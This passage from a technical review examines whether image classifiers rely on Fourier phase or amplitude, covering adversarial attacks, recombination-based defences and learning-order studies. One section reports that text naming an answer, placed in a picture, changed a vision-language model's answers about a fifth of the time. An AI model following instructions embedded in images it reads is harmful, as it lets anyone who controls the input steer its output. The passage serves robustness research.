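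This may be because PGD puts more of its perturbation at right angles to the image's waves. Tan and colleagues did not report how the perturbation's strength was divided between phase and amplitude, so their results can't distinguish a larger phase perturbation from a greater sensitivity to phase. Very weak waves, at least, leave more room for changes in amplitude, because turning a wave can change its coefficient by at most twice its amplitude, whereas a strong perturbation can increase the amplitude many times over.

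### Standard and adversarially trained networks

In 2024, Li and colleagues repeated the diagnosis with more attacks and with networks trained to resist them, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Besides PGD, they tested C&W, which maximises a wrong class's lead over the right one, and FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. They also tested Square, which uses random trials instead of gradients.

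For all four attacks, the network with standard training failed completely on the full adversarial images and did better on adversarial amplitude images than on adversarial phase images. One of the attacks, Square, does not use the network's gradients, so the result does not depend on them.

Adversarial training with PGD improved accuracy on all three kinds of image. It also reversed the earlier order, so that the network did better on images with adversarial phase than on those with adversarial amplitude. Li and colleagues inferred that adversarial training teaches a network to use phase patterns that attacks leave intact.

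That may be so, but the perturbations probably changed as well, since an attacker normally computes them afresh for each network. If one kind of change becomes less effective, the attack can shift towards another, and an attack on the robust network may well put a larger share of the perturbation into amplitude. Testing both networks on the same perturbed images would help separate the two explanations.

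A third network was adversarially trained on images whose amplitudes came partly from other, randomly chosen images. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this raised accuracy on full adversarial images and on adversarial phase images, but hardly changed it on adversarial amplitude images. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that mixing amplitudes makes a network concentrate on phase. The result is odd under that interpretation, because a network that had learned to ignore amplitude should have improved most on images where only the amplitudes were adversarial.

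The two studies fit poorly with the 2021 account of ordinary networks. Chen and colleagues' first corollary, that some change in amplitude can defeat an ordinary network, is true. But a network that classified by amplitude would be unaffected by an image with adversarial phase and clean amplitude, and ordinary networks fail on that image more often than on the one with adversarial amplitude and clean phase. The account fits the adversarially trained network better, since adversarial amplitude harms its accuracy more than adversarial phase does. The studies do not bear on the account's explanation of failures under blur or low contrast, because those corruptions act mainly through amplitude.

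These results don't prove that ordinary networks recognise objects mostly by phase. An attack makes whatever tiny change raises the error fastest, and a network can be very sensitive to a cue that contributes little to its predictions on unaltered images.

### Attacks that change only one component

The diagnostic images divide up an attack that someone designed in pixels. An attacker can also work on one spectrum from the start, as Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, did with ordinary photographs. Their attacked image is

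$$x'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big((A\,m)\,e^{i(P+p)}\big)+d$$

where $m$ multiplies each amplitude, $p$ shifts each phase and $d$ changes the pixels directly. They adjusted one of the three at a time, for up to 1,000 steps, to increase the network's error while keeping the total squared change to the pixels small. They then compared success rates at equal image quality, as measured by the average squared pixel error.

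At equal quality, the phase attack was mostly stronger than the amplitude attack. Among the phase, amplitude and pixel attacks, the phase attack was strongest against ViT and Swin, two kinds of vision transformer, while the pixel attack was strongest against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. The phase attack concentrated its distortion in high frequencies against ResNet-50 and in low frequencies against the transformers.

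An attack's success depends partly on how well the search for it works. A pixel attack can produce any image that a phase attack can, so with a perfect search the phase attack would never be stronger than the pixel attack. The amplitude attack may have been at a particular disadvantage. Kim and colleagues first tried adding to the amplitudes, but the search went badly because amplitudes cover such a wide range, so they switched to multiplying them.

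They also ran two tests without any attack. In one, they multiplied all the amplitudes or all the phases by the same factor. ViT-B kept an accuracy of 85.6% after they cut the amplitudes by 90%, whereas cutting the phases did much more harm. This is weak evidence about reliance on amplitude, because cutting every amplitude by 90% only makes the picture dark and low in contrast. The waves keep their relative strengths, but shrinking the phases destroys their alignment.

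The other was a conflict test on recombined images, and it bears directly on the claim of 2021. Kim and colleagues tried every possible pair in their set of photographs and counted the answers:

| Network | Phase donor's class | Amplitude donor's class | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.04% | 0.11% | 97.85% |
| ViT-B | 33.92% | 0.26% | 65.82% |

ResNet-50's prediction matched the amplitude donor in 0.11% of cases, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The revolver classified as a jigsaw puzzle is therefore a rare exception among swaps of this kind, at least for this network. When the prediction matched either donor, it matched the phase donor about 19 times out of 20.

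For almost all the images, however, ResNet-50 named neither donor. Amplitudes from another image stopped it recognising the phase donor but did not make it recognise the amplitude donor. It needs roughly the right amplitudes to recognise an object, but does not identify the object by them. ViT-B performed far better, perhaps because of its training as well as its design, since it was pretrained on a larger collection of images.

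### Phase attacks on MRI and radar images

In *Perturbing the Phase*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) attacked networks that classify prostate MRI scans and satellite radar images, both of which have complex numbers as pixels. They tested ordinary ResNet and ConvNeXt models and complex-valued versions of each, which calculate with complex numbers throughout.

Their phase attack may move each pixel value by up to $\epsilon$ but must keep its magnitude $|x|$ the same. The value therefore moves around a circle, and the largest turn it can make is

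$$2\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2|x|}\right)$$

or any angle at all if $2|x|\le\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=1$, a value of magnitude 10 can turn by 5.7° and a value of magnitude 1 by 60°. The second angle is larger than the 45° of the earlier example because none of the movement goes into changing the magnitude. A matching magnitude attack changes the length of each value and keeps its angle.

Magnitude attacks were generally the weakest. Single-step phase attacks did less damage than unrestricted ones, but multi-step phase attacks did more. On the radar images, multi-step phase attacks reduced performance to zero at every budget of 0.01 or above, while unrestricted attacks did not do so at any budget tested. Eilers and colleagues found this surprising, since an unrestricted attack can make any change that a phase attack can. They suggested that the restriction makes a good perturbation easier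 to find. The experiment therefore shows that phase changes are enough to defeat these networks, but leaves open whether phase is their weakest point.

It also concerns a different kind of phase. The instrument measures a phase angle for each pixel, whereas each phase in a photograph's Fourier transform belongs to a wave that covers the entire picture. A photograph's pixels have no phase of their own to attack, so these results don't carry over to the classifiers that Chen and colleagues described.

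### Phase drift in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, made changes to pictures that leave the meaning intact, and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answer changed. These are the rates for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, on a set of questions called SEED-Bench:

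| Change to the picture | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Empty box | 4.3% |
| Shift with wrap-around | 6.2% |
| Random text | 6.4% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% |
| Rotation | 12.2% |
| Text that names an answer | 19.2% |

For 37.6% of the pictures, at least one altered version changed the answer. Wani and colleagues attribute such failures to "spectral and phase drift", meaning that the alterations disturb the picture's frequency content and the alignment of its waves.

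The evidence for the phase part of the claim is indirect. The experiments added noise limited to low or high frequencies, removed one band or the other, and ran PGD attacks within each band. Noise in either band changed about half the model's answers, and more than 79% of attacks succeeded in each band. These results are good evidence that the model is sensitive to the whole range of frequencies, but every operation altered or removed whole waves, so none can distinguish an effect of phase from an effect of amplitude.

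The wrap-around shift comes closest to testing phase alone, because it leaves the amplitude spectrum unchanged. It changed only 6.2% of answers and moved the model's internal representation of the picture by an average of 4.1% of the typical distance between unrelated pictures. But it is a mild test, because a shift keeps the waves aligned with one another and changes only where they meet. It also creates a seam where opposite edges of the picture join and moves objects relative to the patches the model divides its input into, so even these few changes may have other causes.

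Rotation changed twice as many answers, but it also rotates the amplitude spectrum, so it is not a pure phase change either. Wani and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the most disruptive change, which is that the model treats the added words as an instruction. Random text of the same size and in the same place was a third as disruptive.

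## 2021 to 2025: recombination added to adversarial training

Training that makes amplitude useless for predicting the class gives networks almost no protection against attack on its own, though it should protect them if they fail mainly because they rely on amplitude. In 2022, Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with APR-SP, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 0.3%, compared with 0.0% after standard training. APR-SP made almost no difference to a Wide ResNet (0.3% with it and 0.2% without) and none to a DenseNet (0.0% both ways). When Tan and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately in 2023, APR-P reached 3.6% and APR-S 0.3%.

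This fits the diagnostic experiments, in which adversarial phases alone fooled ordinary networks on about three quarters of images. A network that ignored amplitude completely could still be attacked through phase.

One network, the ResNet-50 trained on phase-only images, resisted PGD a little without training on attacked images. It kept 15.2% accuracy, but this may be an artefact. Setting every amplitude of a 32×32 image to 1 gives pixel values with a root-mean-square size of 1/32, or about an eighth of the contrast of a typical photograph. Unless the researchers rescaled the images, ordinary test photographs would have much higher contrast than the network's training images. They could push its outputs to extremes where the gradients that PGD follows almost vanish. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help show whether the resistance is real.

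### APR combined with adversarial training

Chen and colleagues had already tried APR together with adversarial training in 2021. They recombined the training images first, attacked the results with FGSM, and trained a ResNet-18 on the attacked versions. They then tested it with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM adversarial training | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| With Cutout (hides a random square) | 81.3% | 41.6% |
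| With APR-P | 85.3% | 44.1% |
| With APR-S | 83.5% | 45.0% |
| With APR-SP | 84.3% | 45.7% |

APR-SP added 2.5 points, and clean accuracy rose slightly too. As with common corruptions, APR-S helped more than APR-P.

The gain did not carry over to stronger kinds of adversarial training. In 2023, Tan and colleagues added APR to PGD training and to TRADES, a method that trains on clean images and penalises the network when an attack changes its prediction. Its loss is

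$$\ell(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'}\,\ell\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

where $x'$ is any image within the attacker's budget and $\beta$ sets how much weight the penalty gets.

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ResNet-50 | 82.8% | 44.4% |
| With APR-P | 65.5% | 44.7% |
| With APR-S | 83.7% | 43.6% |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 82.5% | 43.1% |
| With APR-P | 85.8% | 33.9% |
| With APR-S | 85.2% | 30.8% |

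Adding APR to PGD training barely changed robustness, and APR-P lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. Adding APR to TRADES lowered accuracy under attack by 9 to 12 points.

### Adversarial amplitude swap

Tan and colleagues proposed a different combination, which takes the new amplitudes from an attacked copy of the same image. The method works as follows:

1. Attack a clean training image, using the network as it stands at that moment.
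2. Recombine the clean and attacked images into the adversarial amplitude image of the diagnostic tests, which has the attack's amplitudes and clean phases.
3. Train on the result with the correct label, either alone or together with the clean image.

The phases stay the same throughout training, while the amplitudes change with every new attack. Tan and colleagues argued that the network therefore learns to recognise objects from phase and resist harmful changes in amplitude. They also tried the opposite recombination, the adversarial phase image.

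There is a simpler explanation for what the swap does. At each frequency it keeps only the change in amplitude, and

$$\big|\,|X_{\mathrm{adv}}|-|X|\,\big|\le|X_{\mathrm{adv}}-X|$$

Summing the squares over all frequencies shows that the total squared change to the pixels cannot exceed that of the original attack, apart from any effect of clipping. It is often much smaller. In the earlier example of a right-angled perturbation to a strong wave, the amplitude barely changed, so the swap would remove nearly all of the perturbation. Training on adversarial amplitude images therefore exposes the network to a weaker attack.

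The main 2022 experiment mixed clean images with images attacked using FGSM with a budget of 8/255. In the table, the $l_2$ attack has a budget of 0.5, and the last column gives accuracy under common corruptions at the highest severity.

| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, $l_\infty$ | PGD, $l_2$ | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean only | 94.8% | 65.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 80.9% |
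| | APR-SP | 94.6% | 66.2% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 85.9% |
| | Clean and attacked | 93.3% | 87.4% | 3.4% | 7.9% | 83.7% |
| | Clean and adversarial amplitude | 92.8% | 78.5% | 30.6% | 54.3% | 84.9% |
| | Clean and adversarial phase | 89.1% | 69.8% | 33.5% | 57.0% | 82.9% |
| Wide ResNet | Clean only | 94.1% | 66.8% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 79.3% |
| | APR-SP | 94.3% | 64.5% | 0.3% | 7.0% | 85.1% |
| | Clean and attacked | 86.1% | 63.7% | 45.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
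| | Clean and adversarial amplitude | 91.3% | 72.4% | 28.7% | 51.7% | 82.4% |
| | Clean and adversarial phase | 88.3% | 65.7% | 38.4% | 54.2% | 81.2% |
| DenseNet | Clean only | 93.4% | 57.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 78.3% |
| | APR-SP | 93.7% | 59.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 84.5% |
| | Clean and attacked | 87.4% | 56.6% | 31.6% | 46.8% | 81.1% |
| | Clean and adversarial amplitude | 91.9% | 70.6% | 22.1% | 40.4% | 82.3% |
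| | Clean and adversarial phase | 88.8% | 56.7% | 25.4% | 48.7% | 81.7% |

Training with adversarial amplitude images improved both kinds of robustness over standard training and lowered clean accuracy by only two or three points. But ordinary adversarial training was better against $l_\infty$ PGD by 17 points for the Wide ResNet and 9.5 points for the DenseNet.

In those two networks, training on full attacks gave the lowest clean accuracy and the highest PGD accuracy, training on adversarial amplitude images gave the reverse, and training on adversarial phase images fell in between. One would expect this trade-off if the swap simply weakens the attack. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which weaker attacks during training improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images. They did not include a control that used ordinary adversarial training with a smaller budget, matched to the size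 of the swapped perturbations.

Adversarial phase images, whose phases are not clean, gave better PGD accuracy than adversarial amplitude images in all three networks. This fits poorly with the idea that robustness comes from learning to rely on clean phases.

### Catastrophic and robust overfitting

After ordinary adversarial training, the ResNet-18 in the table resisted FGSM but not PGD, which is the catastrophic overfitting described in the first section. A ResNet-50 that the researchers trained with FGSM in 2023 is a more extreme case. It correctly classified 90.0% of clean images, 97.1% of FGSM images and only 1.5% of PGD images. FGSM no longer worked as an attack on this model, because it made the images easier to classify.

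When trained on adversarial amplitude images instead, the same network scored 74.1% against FGSM and 39.9% against PGD. Training on adversarial phase images worked about as well, at 71.8% and 40.7%, so preventing the collapse did not depend on keeping the phases clean. Recombination may help because FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly the full budget, a regular pattern that a network can learn to recognise. Recombination removes part of the perturbation, leaving changes of many different sizes.

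APR gave some protection too. A Wide ResNet trained only on FGSM images had 19.1% accuracy against PGD without APR, and 36.4% when the researchers applied APR before the attack. With APR, its accuracy on clean images fell from 86.8% to 83.2%.

How much the swap helps depends on whether ordinary training would have collapsed. The 2022 paper compares the two on three networks and two image sets, with both FGSM and PGD as the training attack. All networks also trained on clean images, and the figures are accuracies under 20 steps of $l_\infty$ PGD:

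| Image set | Network | FGSM training, ordinary | FGSM training, swap | PGD training, ordinary | PGD training, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 3.4% | 30.6% | 53.9% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 45.7% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 31.6% | 22.1% | 37.3% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 20.7% | 12.6% | 20.8% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 18.7% | 14.8% |
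| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 13.9% | 7.2% | 17.4% | 15.1% |

The swap gave more protection than ordinary training in only two of twelve comparisons, both where ordinary FGSM training had collapsed. It made single-step training, which needs little compute, more reliable, but it gave less protection where ordinary training worked.

Robust overfitting is a slower failure that affects multi-step training. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines, while error on attacked training images keeps falling. Tan and colleagues tracked a Wide ResNet's PGD accuracy through training. The network overfitted when random cropping or horizontal flipping was the only augmentation, but not when it was trained with clean and adversarial amplitude images together.

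The 2022 paper reports that a network trained only on adversarial amplitude images also overfitted, but the 2023 paper reports that it did not. Neither paper compares the swap with early stopping, an established remedy for overfitting that keeps the version of the network from before the decline.

Tan and colleagues also tried training with an attack that could change each pixel by half the brightness range, which makes images almost unrecognisable. Training on adversarial amplitude images preserved more corruption accuracy than training on fully attacked images (80.2% against 63.5% at the highest severity). Neither protected much against normal-strength $l_\infty$ PGD, with accuracies of 2.1% and 0.0% respectively.

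### The gains reported in 2023

The later paper reports much better results for PGD training, this time with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Here the corruption column is an average over all severities.

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only | 82.8% | 60.0% | 44.4% | 78.9% |
| Adversarial amplitude only | 89.1% | 74.6% | 50.1% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial phase only | 87.4% | 72.0% | 46.3% | 83.8% |
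| Clean and attacked | 84.7% | 61.4% | 54.3% | 80.8% |
| Clean and adversarial amplitude | 89.3% | 74.3% | 60.4% | 85.7% |
| Clean and adversarial phase | 86.9% | 70.5% | 56.8% | 83.3% |

When training also included clean images, adversarial amplitude images improved clean accuracy by 4.6 points, PGD accuracy by 6.1 and corruption accuracy by 4.9. The swap also improved TRADES. For a ResNet-18, PGD accuracy rose from 43.1% to 51.8% at $\beta=3$, but only from 44.5% to 46.4% at $\beta=6$. Gains for other networks at $\beta=6$ ranged from 0.3 points for a DenseNet to 7.6 for a ResNet-50.

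Performance also became more even across corruptions. Ordinary PGD training, without clean images, left a network at 71% in fog, nearly 12 points below its best corruption. With adversarial amplitude images the gap between best and worst was 7.6 points. (The paper puts it at 6.5, which leaves out the 89.0% that its own table gives for changed brightness.)

The 6.1-point gain is hard to reconcile with the 2022 results, in which ordinary PGD training did better in all six comparisons. The two papers used different networks and different attacks. The 2022 paper gives the step size of its test attack as 0.1, about three times the $l_\infty$ budget. If that figure is right, every step would move each pixel to one end of its permitted range, which is a crude way to search. The 2023 paper used the more usual 2/255.

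The large gap between the FGSM and PGD results is another reason for caution. With adversarial amplitude images alone, accuracy was 24.5 points lower under PGD than under FGSM. In tests by Li and colleagues on a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training, it was only 5.6 points lower, and it fell another 3.7 under AutoAttack. A wide gap suggests that a network's gradients are a poor guide to its weaknesses, so a stronger attack might find many more. Neither paper by Tan and colleagues used AutoAttack, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would remain under it.

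### Dual Adversarial Training

Li and colleagues did use AutoAttack in their 2024 study. They wanted new amplitudes that were harder for a network to exploit than those of a random image. Amplitudes from an image that is too different, they reasoned, obscure the information in the phases, while training with amplitudes from one that is too similar does little to change the network. They drew on earlier work, including a phase-aware defence by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), which they cite as evidence that focusing on phase helps networks learn features that corruptions leave intact.

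Their method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), trains a second network to produce the amplitudes. This generator has four simple layers. Its inputs are 100 random numbers and the classifier's scores for the image. For each training image $x$, the procedure is:

1. Attack $x$ with five gradient steps to get $x'$.
2. Have the generator produce an amplitude spectrum $A_G$.
3. Mix it with the image's own amplitudes, in a proportion $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1, and keep the image's phases:

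$$\hat{x}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big(\big[\lambda A_G+(1-\lambda)A_x\big]\,e^{iP_x}\Big)$$

4. Attack $\hat{x}$ with five steps as well, to get $\hat{x}'$.
5. Update the classifier to lower the loss, and the generator to raise it.

The shared objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_\psi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(L(x)+L(\hat{x})\big)+\omega\,D_{JS}\big(f(x),f(\hat{x})\big)\Big]$$

$$L(x)=\ell(f(x),y)+\beta\,D_{KL}\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$$

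where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\psi$ for the generator's. $D_{KL}$ and $D_{JS}$ measure how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The loss therefore penalises wrong answers on unattacked images, predictions that change under attack, and predictions that change with the new amplitudes. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 15 and $\omega$ to 2.

The generator's last step is a sigmoid function, which keeps every output between 0 and 1, but most of a photograph's amplitudes are well above 1 in the transform that the paper defines. Unless the code rescales the outputs, mixing them in would mainly darken the picture and lower its contrast.

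### How much Dual Adversarial Training gains

Averaged over several attacks, DAT improved a ResNet-18's accuracy over the best earlier methods in the comparison by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64 images. Much of the average gain comes from results under FGSM and PGD. The gains under AutoAttack are mostly smaller, as the table shows. "Extra techniques" are mainly ways of perturbing or averaging a network's weights during training, and "synthetic" means that a diffusion model supplied additional training images.

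| Network | Image set | Additions | Best earlier method | DAT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | None | 50.5% | 51.4% | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | None | 25.8% | 27.1% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | None | 16.3% | 17.5% | 1.2 |
| WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | None | 54.4% | 56.5% | 2.1 |
| WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100 | None | 29.5% | 30.8% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Extra techniques | 52.3% | 52.8% | 0.5 |
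| WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | Extra techniques | 57.9% | 58.1% | 0.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | Extra techniques, 20 million synthetic images | 67.8% | 68.2% | 0.4 |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | Extra techniques, 50 million synthetic images | 39.2% | 39.4% | 0.2 |

The WRN models are Wide ResNets, much larger than the network Tan and colleagues used. The gain from recombination shrinks as the competing methods get stronger. On CIFAR-10, networks also trained on synthetic images score about ten points higher than those that were not, so the extra data helps far more than recombination does. When the paper appeared in 2024, the earlier method in the last row had the best AutoAttack result for its architecture on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness.

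DAT's gains are fairly reliable by the standards of this literature. Except for the synthetic-data results, they are averages over seven training runs, and the ResNet-18 scores without additions varied by only about 0.2 points. The gains also did not reduce accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100 without additions, a ResNet-18 trained with DAT classified 62.6% of clean images correctly, four points more than with any competing method.

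DAT is also fairly fast, taking 218 seconds for one pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 187 for ordinary PGD training. It attacks twice as many images but uses five steps for each instead of the usual ten. Li and colleagues kept the shorter attack effective by having it maximise the change in the network's prediction as well as the error.

### Whether the gain comes from phase

To see which parts of DAT mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time. They also replaced the recombined images with three common augmentations. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and AutoAugment applies a learned set of changes in geometry and colour. These are a ResNet-18's accuracies under AutoAttack:

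| Added to the adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.5% | 24.9% |
| Amplitudes mixed from random images | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| Generated amplitudes, without mixing | 50.1% | 25.4% |
| CutMix | 50.1% | 26.2% |
| Cutout | 50.3% | 26.3% |
| AutoAugment | 50.4% | 26.4% |
| Full DAT | 51.4% | 27.1% |

Mixing in amplitudes from random images, the manipulation closest to earlier recombination methods, added only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, within the variation between runs. Hiding a random square of the image did slightly better. The larger gain came from the generator, which is trained to produce amplitudes that the classifier handles badly. DAT may therefore work partly because it adds a second adversarial attack, regardless of whether that attack changes amplitude or phase. A generator that altered phases or pixels instead would test this.

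Replacing the amplitudes completely also worked less well than partly mixing them. If the benefit came only from teaching the network to ignore amplitude, complete replacement should work at least as well. Li and colleagues concluded that the network still needs some of the original amplitude information.

DAT also depends on using separate normalisation layers for ordinary and altered images, which the single-wave method AFA uses too. With shared layers, DAT's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 fell to 46.5%, three percentage points lower than with training without recombined images.

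The paper includes a proof that DAT drives the weight on amplitude features towards zero, leaving phase features to decide the class. The proof extends Xu and colleagues' 2021 argument that training reduces the weight on features that vary between altered copies of an image. It assumes that amplitude features vary more than phase features, on the grounds that DAT alters only amplitude. But DAT also trains on attacked images, and attacks change phase as well. In addition, a penalty on variable features encourages a network to use them less, but not necessarily to stop using them.

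DAT did not remove robust overfitting, so the researchers had to limit the number of training epochs when they did not use weight perturbation. They did not test DAT on common corruptions, the problem recombination was originally meant to address, and list this as future work.

All these adversarial training studies are limited by their use of small images, and none tested full-size ImageNet photographs. Even moving up to Tiny ImageNet can change the results. When Tan and colleagues adapted a pretrained ResNet-18 to it in 2022, the model's accuracy under $l_\infty$ PGD attack was 1.9% after ordinary FGSM training and 0.5% after training with adversarial amplitude images.

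### Correcting both spectra at test time

A defence from 2025 leaves the trained network unchanged and alters the image before classification. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* argues that such a defence has to address both spectra, because phase reflects an object's structure and noise easily disturbs amplitude. The method, called PAP, learns two "prompts" for each class $c$, a pattern $p_c$ to add to the phases and a pattern $a_c$ to add to the amplitudes:

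$$x^{p}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big((A_x+w\,a_c)\,e^{i(P_x+p_c)}\Big)$$

At test time the network classifies the image once, adds the prompts for the class it predicted, and classifies the result. The first prediction may be wrong, so the training also rewards prompts that still lead to the right answer when they belong to the wrong class.

The weight $w$ controls how much the amplitude prompts contribute. Every five epochs, the researchers multiplied $w$ by the ratio of the accuracy with amplitude prompts alone to the accuracy with phase prompts alone. It ended at 0 for networks with standard training, so PAP corrects only phase there. It ended between 0.26 and 0.33 for adversarially trained networks.

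This agrees with the researchers' earlier test. Restoring an attacked image's clean phases raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 47.8%, while restoring its clean amplitudes raised it to only 13.4%. In an adversarially trained network, the two had nearly the same effect, raising accuracy to 69.0% and 70.1% respectively.

The weights exaggerate the difference between amplitude and phase prompts because each update multiplies the weight by the ratio of their effectiveness. Training lasted 100 epochs, which allows about 20 updates. If $w$ starts at 1 and amplitude prompts are consistently half as effective as phase prompts, $w$ ends at $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. A final weight of 0.3 corresponds to an average ratio of about 0.94, so in adversarially trained networks the amplitude prompts were almost as useful as the phase prompts.

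PAP's gains against AutoAttack are less impressive than they look, because the attacks targeted the network without its prompts, and almost any later change to an image can spoil a perturbation made for the unaltered version. On CIFAR-10, PAP raised an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 37.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.1%. It raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 44.9% to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy. But a Gaussian blur without prompts raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 55.5%, more than PAP did without blur.

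An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and plans for it, is a fairer test. The researchers retrained PAP against such an attack, then ran the attack for 20 and 40 steps. The ordinary network's accuracy was 27.9% after 20 steps and 17.6% after 40, and more steps would probably lower it further. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 47.9% to 47.0%. A similar network without prompts scored 46.8% in the paper's preliminary test, so the prompts seem to add about a point at most.

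Even this attack assumes that the defence always uses the correct class's prompts, but PAP selects them according to the network's first prediction. An attacker who knew this could also try to change that prediction, so that PAP added the wrong class's prompts.

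## 2026: networks learn amplitude first and phase later

Most experiments on reliance tested networks only after training, so they could not detect any shift from amplitude to phase during training. Ricci and colleagues therefore followed small networks as they learned, and found that the networks learned amplitude before phase. They also worked out why phase is hard to learn in principle, and why natural images make it easier.

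### Pairs of pixels and larger groups

The theory concerns images whose statistics are the same at every position, such as small patches cut at random from a large piece of cloth. Amplitude alone determines the pairwise statistics of such images (see the first section), which are averages over many images of the product of two pixel values.

To see why, take a one-dimensional image of $N$ pixels, with the average brightness subtracted, and let $X_k=A_ke^{iP_k}$ be its coefficient at frequency $k$. The pairwise statistics of the pixels contain the same information as the averages

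$$\mathbb{E}\big[X_k\overline{X_l}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[A_kA_l\,e^{i(P_k-P_l)}\big]$$

If $k=l$, the phases cancel and leave the average squared amplitude. If $k\neq l$, shifting every image by $a$ pixels multiplies the average by $e^{-2\pi i(k-l)a/N}$. But a shift can't change statistics that are the same everywhere, so the average must be zero. The phases have no effect in either case.

Products of three coefficients can depend on phase. The product $X_kX_l\overline{X_{k+l}}$ has the angle $P_k+P_l-P_{k+l}$, which stays the same when the image shifts, so its average can show that three waves tend to line up in a particular way, as they do at an edge. To learn from phase in such images, a network has to detect relations among at least three pixels.

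### Cotton and lace

The main experiment used a fully connected network with two layers and 30 hidden units. It learned to output 1 for greyscale patches of cotton and −1 for patches of lace. The researchers trained it from eight random starting points. Throughout training, they used the conflict test from the first section to compare the network's errors on original and phase-swapped patches. Each swapped patch kept the label of the fabric that supplied its amplitudes.

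At first the network learned nothing useful. Then its errors on the original and swapped patches fell together, so at this stage it was using only amplitude. Later its error became higher on the swapped patches than on the originals, so phase was now affecting its answers. This doesn't show that phase mattered more than amplitude.

### The same order in larger networks

Earlier work had found a similar order in much larger networks. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and copies of it on artificial versions of the images. One artificial set kept only the average image of each class and its pairwise statistics, so its images looked like coloured noise. For about the first 50 training steps, the copy trained on this set classified real photographs as well as the network trained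 on them. Copies trained on more realistic artificial images kept up for about 1,000 or 2,000 steps, depending on the set.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, did the reverse by training networks on real images and testing them on edited ones. The edits gave each image the average and pairwise statistics of another class while changing the pixels as little as possible. A network that ignored these statistics would almost never choose the other class. ConvNeXt networks chose it more than 40% of the time after 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, then less often with further training. Vision transformers behaved similarly, and network size made little difference.

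Image generators also seem to learn pairwise statistics first. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a diffusion model to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it did equally well on real images and on random ones with the same average and pairwise statistics. After that, it did better on the real images.

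These studies are only indirect evidence about amplitude, because the statistics of object photographs vary with position. For example, the sky is usually at the top and the object is often near the middle. The average image of a class can show this layout, and it has phases as well as amplitudes, so a network that learns averages and pairwise statistics first may use some phase information from the start. The cotton and lace experiment is a more direct test of whether networks learn amplitude before phase, but it used only two fabrics and a small network.

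### A phase signal hidden in noise

To measure how hard it is to learn from phase alone, Ricci and colleagues designed an artificial task in which nothing else distinguishes the classes:

1. For the first class, generate $N$ pixels of Gaussian noise. Each wave's phase is equally likely to be any angle.
2. For the second class, generate noise in the same way, then pick out one wave, always at the same frequency.
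3. Change that wave's phase from $\varphi$ to $\varphi+\varepsilon\sin\varphi+U$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the change and $U$ is 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° at random. Leave its amplitude and all the other waves alone.
4. Train a single artificial neuron to tell the two classes apart.

The sine term makes the phases cluster around 180°, and the random quarter-turns spread that cluster equally over four angles. Without the quarter-turns, the wave's light stripes would tend to fall in the same place, which pairwise statistics would reveal.

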